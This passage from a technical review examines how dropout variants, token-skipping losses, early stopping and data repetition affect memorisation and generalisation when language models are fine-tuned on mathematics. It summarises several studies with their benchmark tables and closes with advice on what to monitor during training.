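They also compared the loss on tokens of different difficulty. For the half that the original model had found easiest to predict, loss soon fell to near zero and stayed there. For the hardest quarter, it fell and then rose markedly. In their example solution, the hard tokens tend to determine where the reasoning goes next, while the easy ones complete a phrase or a routine calculation.

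Their method, EntroDrop, masks only easy tokens:

1. The original model calculates the entropy at each token, which is low when it is confident about its prediction.
2. The half of the tokens with the lowest entropy can be masked.
3. At each training step, the trainer draws a rate γ at random between 0 and a ceiling, and masks each of these tokens with probability γ.
4. The trainer replaces the embedding of a masked token with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. (Replacing it with zeros made training unstable.)

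The ceiling rises during training:

ceiling at step j = γmax / (1 + exp(−s × (j − j₀)))

The constant j₀ is roughly the step at which the model would otherwise begin to overfit, and s controls how quickly masking increases. The ceiling starts near zero, reaches half of γmax at step j₀ and then approaches γmax. With γmax at 0.1, EntroDrop late in training masks an average of about 5% of half the tokens, or only about one token in 40 overall.

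Wang and colleagues compared EntroDrop with other methods on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The training data were 60% mathematics and 40% general text, with only 20 million distinct mathematics tokens. The smallest model was therefore trained on the mathematics for about 90 epochs, and the others for about 30. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, then on five general ones.

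| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.52% / 52.84% | 54.06% / 64.69% | 50.64% / 75.60% |
| Weight decay | 44.74% / 52.40% | 54.48% / 64.79% | 51.58% / 74.58% |
| Ordinary dropout | 45.00% / 51.38% | 54.06% / 64.96% | 51.40% / 74.74% |
| NEFTune | 44.86% / 52.34% | 54.28% / 65.17% | 50.88% / 74.70% |
| Masking tokens at random | 44.78% / 52.42% | 54.06% / 64.98% | 51.14% / 74.44% |
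| EntroDrop | 45.54% / 53.34% | 55.02% / 65.09% | 51.76% / 75.48% |

EntroDrop had the highest average mathematics score on all three models, but the gains are small. Wang and colleagues report them as relative percentages, so their "+2.29%" for Qwen3-0.6B is a rise of about one percentage point, from 44.52% to 45.54%. The score on MATH fell from 40.6% to 38.9%, while GSM8K and two other benchmarks improved.

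The table gives only each method's best saved version, so it doesn't show what happened later in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy still declined with weight decay or NEFTune, but with ordinary dropout or EntroDrop it kept rising after the unregularised model had collapsed.

Weight decay failed because it barely changed the model. Each update covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run on Qwen3-0.6B took about 1,430 updates. With a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and λ at 0.5, the strongest setting tried, the decay could have shrunk a weight by at most 0.7%. Weight decay could matter more in a longer run.

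With ordinary dropout, the smallest model's general average fell by 1.5 points, mainly because its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 44.3% to 35.5%. After similar training on code, its IFEval score fell from 42.4% to 13.5%. Wang and colleagues introduced dropout after the model had been pretrained and had learned to follow instructions. Unlike Cobbe and colleagues, they did not first pretrain it further with dropout.

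Differences of about one point may also be due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the training run was so short that weight decay could have shrunk the weights by at most 0.24%, yet the model trained with it averaged 0.94 points higher in mathematics than the model trained without regularisation. EntroDrop gained 1.12 points on the same model. Choosing each method's best saved version by its benchmark scores inflates every result, probably most for methods whose accuracy stays high for longer, because they have more good versions to choose from.

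The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-0.6B as the masking became stronger.

| γmax | Average mathematics accuracy | Epoch with lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% | 25 | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 44.86% | 50 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | 44.94% | 50 | 0.689 |
| 0.2 | 43.80% | 100 | 0.680 |
| 0.4 | 42.68% | after 125 | 0.670 |

Stronger masking delayed overfitting and steadily lowered the validation loss, but masking rates above 0.1 also lowered accuracy. Of the five settings, a rate of 0.4 gave the best validation loss but the lowest accuracy, below that of the model trained without masking, so validation loss was a poor basis for choosing the rate.

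The accuracy at γmax = 0.1 is 44.94% here and 45.54% in the main comparison, which uses the same value. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it comes from variation between runs, that variation is more than half as large as EntroDrop's whole gain.

The benefit of masking easy tokens in particular is also uncertain. In a separate comparison on mathematics, masking easy tokens gave 45.32%, masking hard tokens 44.84% and masking at random 44.78%. On code, EntroDrop scored 32.97% and random masking 32.90%, compared with 29.00% without regularisation. The evidence that masking helps when data repeat many times is therefore stronger than the evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

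### Dropout in adapters

Many developers fine-tune only a small addition to a model, because this takes much less memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large table of weights W and trains two narrow tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

weights in use = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is the width of the narrow tables, and α scales the addition. Small adapters can still overfit. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, warns that ordinary dropout may not be enough when the fine-tuning data are scarce or specialised.

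In *Loop Dropout*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a form of dropout for looped language models, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times. Their main test model, Ouro-1.4B, uses four loops that share one adapter. After ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, the adapter was useful mostly in the last loop. Switching it on in only the fourth loop cut the loss by 32%, compared with 12% in only the first.

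During training, Loop Dropout switches the adapter off at random in half the loops and doubles its strength in the others. The model always runs all four loops. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B for one epoch on 100,000 GSM8K-type problems and repeated each experiment three times.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 85.34% | 38.87% | 111 minutes |
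| LoRA with ordinary adapter dropout | 85.77% | 42.13% | 445 minutes |
| Loop Dropout | 86.53% | 47.53% | 129 minutes |

The gain was largest on MATH-500, whose competition problems are unlike the training problems. Little of this gain came from better presentation of answers, which accounted for much of the gain in some of the reinforcement-learning experiments. Of the 8.67 points, 7.87 came from problems on which both models gave an answer the scoring program could read.

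The doubling is essential. Without it, the adapter acts in two of the four loops on average during training but in all four afterwards, so the finished model gets twice the adjustment it trained with. When every method used the same training settings, dropout without the doubling scored 39.33% on MATH-500, compared with 40.13% for ordinary LoRA and 44.00% for Loop Dropout. Loop Dropout's gain over ordinary LoRA was less than half as large as when Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

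When the finished models were tested with the adapter active only in the third loop, the one trained with Loop Dropout solved 86.2% of GSM8K and the one trained with ordinary LoRA solved 2.6%. This is direct evidence that dropout can teach a network several ways to perform the same skill. Training lasted only one epoch, so the gain probably has little to do with repeated examples. Most language models also don't reuse their layers in this way.

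### Dropout in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, dropout can add variety to a model's attempts at a problem. GRPO learns nothing when all the attempts are identical. This happens with COCONUT, a kind of model that does its intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words. An ordinary model picks its words partly at random, but COCONUT's hidden steps are the same every time.

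*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) varies a model's attempts at a problem by switching off a different random set of signals for each one. GRPO compares the probability of a solution before and after an update, and a fresh random set would change that probability even if no weight had changed. Jung therefore stores each set and reuses it during the update. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.29% to 29.01%, about 23 more problems out of 1,319. This gain is small and comes from a single comparison.

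This experiment does not address memorisation, and it does not show whether dropout would slow the loss of rare solutions that Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured in ordinary models. Jung notes that developers have largely abandoned dropout as a regulariser.

### Losses that skip tokens

Dropout makes word-for-word recall harder but doesn't rule it out, because a model that sees a passage often enough with different parts missing can still learn all of it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, avoid this by leaving out the same parts every time. Their goldfish loss is the usual next-token loss with about one token in every k left out. The model still receives those tokens as input but is never trained to predict them.

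A formula called a hash uses the 13 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it, so the same passage loses the same tokens wherever it appears. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess each skipped token. Suppose it correctly predicts each memorised token with probability 0.999 and each skipped one with probability 0.95. If one token in three is skipped, its chance of reproducing 256 tokens without a mistake falls from 77% to 1%.

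Hans and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the usual loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a separate pretraining experiment, the goldfish loss hardly changed benchmark scores, but the model needed about a third more text to train on the same number of predictions.

The method also works on larger models when it skips far fewer tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped 2% of tokens in models with up to 8 billion weights. After 128 exposures, scores for overlap with the original text (1 is a perfect copy) stayed below 0.4, compared with more than 0.95 for most passages under the usual loss.

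Token skipping does little to prevent the kinds of memorisation that matter most in mathematics. In the same calculation, the chance of reciting a 16-token passage falls only from 98% to 75%. A final answer may be a single token, and with k = 4 about three quarters of such answers would still count towards the loss, so the model could memorise them.

Rewording also weakens the goldfish loss, because a small change before a token changes the hash that decides whether the token is skipped. *Apertus* (2025), a report on openly developed models, found the method fragile on near-duplicate passages. The model can then learn from one copy the tokens that it skipped in another. This matters for mathematics problems, which often circulate in slightly different wordings.

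A developer can also penalise memorisation directly during fine-tuning. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) adds a penalty when the model becomes much more confident about a short sequence of tokens than it was before fine-tuning. This requires running the original model alongside the one being fine-tuned.

### When dropout is worth using

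Dropout is worth trying when a developer has to train on a small dataset for tens of epochs and can't get more data. Current models usually pretrain without dropout, so starting at the 5% or 10% that Wang and colleagues tried is safer than starting at the 20% that Cobbe and colleagues used after extra pretraining. The developer should also test skills outside mathematics, such as following instructions. With a single pass over varied data, ordinary dropout is more likely to slow learning than to help.

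There is less reason to expect dropout to remove memorised solution patterns. A rule such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the next" works on many training problems, so a model trained with dropout can learn backup routes for it, just as it can for a general method. Neither Cobbe and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether dropout weakens such rules, which would require comparing their models on known problems and on variants that need a different method.

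## Early stopping, repeated data and fresh solutions

Dropout changes what a model receives on each pass through its training data, while early stopping limits the number of passes. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Keep some problems out of training as a validation set.
2. At regular intervals, save a copy of the model and measure it on the validation set.
3. Stop when the measure has not improved for a fixed number of checks, called the patience.
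4. Keep the saved copy with the best result.

Early stopping assumes that a network learns what its examples have in common before it memorises them individually. Du and colleagues' small addition model learned in that order, but in grokking a network memorises first and generalises later.

The best stopping point also depends on the measure. In Cobbe and colleagues' 100-epoch run, stopping based on test loss would have ended training almost at once, test@100 within a few epochs (they chose two), and test@1 only near the end. Test@256 and test@1 diverge in a similar way when a model is overtrained with reinforcement learning.

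Test@1 is the right measure if users will get one answer per question. If a verifier will choose among many solutions, or reinforcement learning will follow, a score over many attempts is more useful. Both measures are noisy. On 400 validation problems, a score of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a two-point drop between checks may be due to chance.

Validation loss takes less computation to measure because the model doesn't have to write solutions, but it can be a poor guide to when to stop training if the worked solutions are long.

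### The claim that fine-tuning memorises

If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly memorised its examples, the safest advice would be to stop very early or use reinforcement learning (RL) instead. The best-known evidence for memorisation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models under one rule and tested them under another.

The first task is a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the rule each time. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule that sum gives 27, so the model has to find another solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8/4.

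The second task is to follow written directions through city streets. The moves available to the model were compass directions in training and "left", "right" and similar words in the test.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B until it could follow the format, then gave two copies equal amounts of further training, one by fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved in the card game and the share of correct moves in navigation.

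| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The collapse in navigation is the strongest result. Every fine-tuning example used compass directions, so the model could fit them all without using the list of allowed moves in the prompt. This is overfitting to a rule, and it resembles the failures on changed-method variants.

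The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker. The gains in the card game were only three or four points, and they depended on feedback from a checking program, which described the result of each wrong attempt before the model tried again. Under the changed rule, the gain was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking but 0.48 points with one.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier fine-tuning. Every run that started from the base model without fine-tuning failed, because the program could not extract a reward from the model's rambling answers. If the model had been fine-tuned too much, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

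### Performance that dips and then recovers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some reported failures of fine-tuning came from stopping training too soon. They point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked solutions, which take longer to learn from.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems for eight epochs of 80 updates each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They tested the fine-tuned model on mathematics and on subjects it had not trained on. The table shows scores over the course of one run on MATH-500, AIME 2024, the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

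| Updates | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average length on MATH-500, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,100 |
| 10 | 79.2% | 11.3% | 38.4% | 62.4% | 1,300 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 25.7% | 14.8% | 36.1% | 22,900 |
| 40 | 88.3% | 38.0% | 37.4% | 46.2% | 7,400 |
| 80 | 91.3% | 50.7% | 43.3% | 59.6% | 6,300 |
| 320 | 95.1% | 60.3% | 53.8% | 67.6% | 5,200 |
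| 640 | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 5,300 |

Early stopping would have ended this run too soon. With a patience of two checks on LiveCodeBench, it would have stopped training at update 40 and kept the copy from update 10, which scored 38.4%. With further training, the model reached 55.1%. IFEval scores took much longer to recover, and a developer who judged the run by them after one epoch would have concluded that fine-tuning had done lasting damage. The dip appeared again when the researchers repeated the run with three random seeds.

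The last column suggests why scores fell. At update 20 the model was writing about 20 times as much as before, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so it seems to have learned to write solutions as long as those it was trained on before it could finish one. Scores recovered as the answers got shorter.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether longer training helps because the model sees each example again or because it gets more updates. They compared two runs with the same batch size and 640 updates each, one going through 2,500 examples eight times and the other going through 20,000 examples once. The run with repeated examples scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, while the other scored 48.0% and 46.8%. Variety still helped when repetition was equal, as a model that saw 20,000 examples eight times in larger batches, again for 640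 updates, scored 66.0% and 63.3%.

The researchers had to train much more aggressively to produce overfitting. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and their usual schedule gradually lowers it towards zero. The table gives the final scores from four runs.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, learning rate 0.00005, falling | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
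| 16 epochs, 0.00005, falling | 95.5% | 68.7% | 58.0% |
| 16 epochs, 0.00005, constant | 94.9% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| 16 epochs, 0.0001, constant | 90.7% | 37.0% | 30.9% |

Only the last run got clearly worse at mathematics. Its AIME score peaked at 56.7% after four epochs, and its answers grew longer again as its scores fell. Early stopping would have prevented a loss of about 20 points on AIME but still left the model 9 points behind the ordinary eight-epoch run. Lowering the learning rate helped more than early stopping would have.

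The recovery depended on the model and the data. Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended slightly below its starting score on MATH-500, and its answers stayed long. When the 14-billion-weight model trained on short human-written solutions of mixed quality, its coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and never recovered. But training the same model on solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, raised its MATH-500 score from 77.8% to 91.5%. Those solutions contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model must have gained from the searching, checking and backtracking in them.

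Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same starting model, questions and number of updates. The fine-tuned model scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, and the better GRPO run scored 19.7%. They don't take this as a general ranking, since they did not match the total compute used by the two methods. The fine-tuned model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, which GRPO did not provide.

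These results show that fine-tuning can transfer to other subjects, but they don't contradict the card-game result, because Ren and colleagues never changed a rule shared by all the training examples. A model can carry a habit of careful working from mathematics to coding and still ignore a changed instruction.

### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko and colleagues studied repetition more systematically. They fine-tuned three base models on long worked solutions covering mathematics, coding and general requests, and compared runs with the same number of updates, up to 51,200. At that maximum, a run could use 51,200 examples once, 1,600 examples 32 times, or 400 examples 128 times. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, which should have favoured the runs without repetition.

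Training repeatedly on a small dataset worked much better than training once on a larger one. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, Olmo3-7B scored 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose substantially with the number of epochs, so a developer who used it to choose a run would have picked one of the worst.

The researchers propose using token accuracy on the training text to decide when to stop training. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training solutions for which the model's most likely next token is the correct one. Scores stopped improving once it reached nearly 100%, which meant the model had memorised the text. The table compares token accuracy with scores for runs of 51,200 updates. Each cell lists token accuracy, average accuracy on one attempt, and the share of problems solved in several attempts (16 on AIME,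 4 on GPQA).

| Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 / 17.2 / 40.1% | 76.6 / 15.0 / 35.2% | 76.6 / 8.4 / 28.8% |
| 8 | 92.2 / 36.5 / 63.8% | 91.6 / 33.4 / 62.8% | 96.1 / 29.1 / 50.3% |
| 16 | 98.0 / 38.5 / 68.5% | 97.7 / 37.6 / 70.9% | 99.9 / 25.7 / 50.7% |
| 32 | 100 / 38.8 / 73.7% | 100 / 36.2 / 61.6% | 100 / 22.9 / 49.7% |
| 128 | 100 / 38.4 / 71.5% | 100 / 30.4 / 61.4% | 100 / 12.4 / 37.6% |

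The signal works well for Olmo3-7B, whose scores level off after 16 epochs, but comes slightly late for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B had its best accuracy at 8 epochs, when token accuracy was 96%, and by 128 epochs its accuracy had fallen by more than half. Stopping at a token accuracy between 95% and 98% would have been safer than waiting for 100%. Repetition may not be the only cause of the drop, because a run of 128 epochs also uses only 400 examples.

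Much of the gain came from learning to finish. Olmo3-7B reached an answer in 24% of its attempts after one epoch and in 89% after 32. The researchers broke down the results on GPQA for 792 attempts at each setting:

| Epochs | Attempts that finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

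If the one-epoch model had finished as often as the 16-epoch model and kept the same accuracy on finished attempts, it would have scored 42%. By that estimate, finishing more often explains the whole gain. The estimate is probably too high, because the attempts the one-epoch model finished may have been on easier questions. A model's reasoning could improve without raising its accuracy on finished attempts if it also began finishing harder questions.

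Solutions with wrong answers were about as useful for training as correct ones. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with wrong solutions and 37.3% with correct ones. This fits the explanation Kopiczko and colleagues favour, that fine-tuning brought out abilities from pretraining and taught the model how a long solution runs from start to finish, though they leave the cause as an open question. Memorising the training text did not stop the models from solving new problems.

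Repetition is already common practice. The s1 and LIMO recipes each use a thousand worked solutions or fewer, and s1 repeats them 5 times and LIMO 15 times. A model fine-tuned this way usually gets more training afterwards, and a score taken at the end of fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the gain survives that training.

### What repetition costs in the next stage

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. When made to reason first, the model could already solve 94.7% of the 221 test problems, which came from the harder levels of MATH-500. Sheikh trained it with a LoRA adapter on its own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. Training mainly changed how often the model reasoned before answering without being made to, from 39% of responses in the base model to 100% in the trained models.

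Sheikh trained three versions for 140 updates of 32 examples:

- The repeated version saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-only version saw 4,480 solutions to as many problems, each once.
- The fresh-solution version saw the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a different correct solution on almost every visit.

The fresh-solution version shows whether any damage comes from repeating the texts or from having few problems. Sheikh then trained each model on material unrelated to mathematics. The mild stage was one epoch of everyday instructions. The harsh stages were only 20 updates, at three times the learning rate, on instructions or on puzzles with only the final answers. For the first four rows of the table, Sheikh continued training the same adapter. For the last two, Sheikh merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new one.

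| Later training | Repeated solutions | Once only | Fresh solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Mild stage | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Harsh stage, instructions | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Harsh stage, bare answers | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Mild stage, new adapter | 96.2% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| Harsh stage, instructions, new adapter | 86.4% | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The three versions were almost identical before the later training, and only the one trained on repeated texts broke. The fresh-solution version was trained on the same few problems, so the repeated texts must have caused the damage. A new adapter protected the repeated-text version in the mild stage but not fully in the harsh one.

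Sheikh offers a partial explanation for the benefit of a new adapter. An update that changes an adapter's two tables by ΔB and ΔA changes their product, B × A, by roughly

B × ΔA + ΔB × A

so the larger the tables are, the further one update moves the weights. Repetition left B about twice as large as single exposure did, and later updates moved those weights 1.6 times as far. A new adapter starts with B at zero in every model, which removes the difference. This doesn't explain why the merged weights were still fragile in the harsh stage, and Sheikh did not test the mechanism directly.

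Five updates of reasoning training recovered 98% of the performance lost in the harsh instruction stage. So did 20 updates on reasoned answers to general questions, which contained almost no mathematics. The model had kept its mathematical knowledge but had stopped reasoning through to the end. Like Kopiczko and colleagues' results on finishing, this suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed how the models worked through a problem.

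Fresh solutions prevented the break in every stage that continued the adapter of the 9-billion-weight model. They took more computation to produce, since Sheikh collected up to eight correct solutions per problem. A model that solves 95% of its problems needs eight or nine attempts to produce eight correct solutions, but one that solves a tenth of them needs about 80. A remedy that took less computation was to make one example in 16 during the later stage a solution from the earlier training. This removed almost all of the damage in a gentler stage of 60 updates, and after the harsh instruction stage the model scored 91.5%, compared with 59.3% without it.

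Fewer passes over the data also helped. The 9-billion-weight model was almost unharmed by both harsh stages after about three passes but lost 9.5 points in the instruction stage after five. However, two other models that Sheikh tested broke after only three passes in one of the harsh stages.

The effect had the same direction in repeated runs, a larger model, another model family and an arithmetic task, but its size is unpredictable. In the harsh instruction stage, the extra loss compared with the once-only version ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs. The result may not apply to s1 and LIMO, which train all the weights, because the experiments used adapters throughout the reasoning training.

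The results were different when Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model could almost never do. On new problems, the repeated version reached 37.9%, the once-only version 66.3%, and the fresh-solution version fell in between. The fresh-solution version lost the most in the later stage. For this new skill, having more problems mattered more than having fresh solutions to the same ones.

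### When to stop distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher model. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The training loss is a KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

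The loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. In several runs, accuracy peaked and then fell while the student kept getting closer to the teacher. The most striking case was a Qwen3-4B student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA was 38.5% when distillation began, only 3.6 points behind its teacher, Qwen3-14B. By the end it had fallen to 28.4%, although the loss had decreased.

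The student wrote new solutions throughout training, so this differs from memorising a text. Even so, a training measure improved while results on unseen problems got worse. Matching the teacher token by token may have undone approaches that reinforcement learning had strengthened and that suited the smaller model better.

A short period of fine-tuning before distillation worked better. The student later reached 30.9% with 25 updates on the teacher's correct solutions, and about 35% with 75 to 150 updates. More fine-tuning helped little and made the student's output less varied. Validation loss first levelled off at around update 100, close to the point where extra fine-tuning stopped helping. Acikgoz and colleagues noticed this only after the runs, so they suggest checking at the plateau but don't present it as a proven rule.

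### What to monitor

A developer can get several measures from one set of samples. If the model writes 16 solutions to each of 400 validation problems, their average accuracy gives test@1, and the share of problems solved at least once gives test@16. The developer can also measure how many solutions reached an answer, how long they were, and how often the finished ones were right. At 5,000 tokens per solution, each check uses about 32 million tokens, so it makes sense to run it less often than a validation loss check.

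These measures help to interpret a falling score. If test@1 falls while solutions get much longer and fewer of them finish, the model may be in the early dip that Ren and colleagues found, in which case stopping would be premature. Late in training, the same signs point to overfitting, and a lower learning rate is probably needed. If test@1 holds steady while test@16 falls, the model's solutions are becoming less varied. Validation loss is most useful for deciding when to end a short warm-up. For longer fine-tuning, token accuracy on the training text better indicates when further passes will add little.

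A developer who plans more training should try it on a copy of the model first. Sheikh's harsh instruction stage took only 20 updates and exposed a weakness that had not shown before. It is worth testing the copy both when it answers freely and when it has to reason first, because the later training can stop a model from reasoning when it answers freely, even if it still can when required to.

Tests outside mathematics should include harmful requests. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematics solutions, the share of such requests it fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed raised the share only to 23.3%.

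None of these measures detects a memorised solution pattern if the validation problems resemble the training problems. A model that always treats a king as 10 would score well on a validation set that uses the same rule. Adding variants that require a different method, and tracking the score on them separately, would show whether further training is improving the model's problem-solving or reinforcing the memorised pattern.
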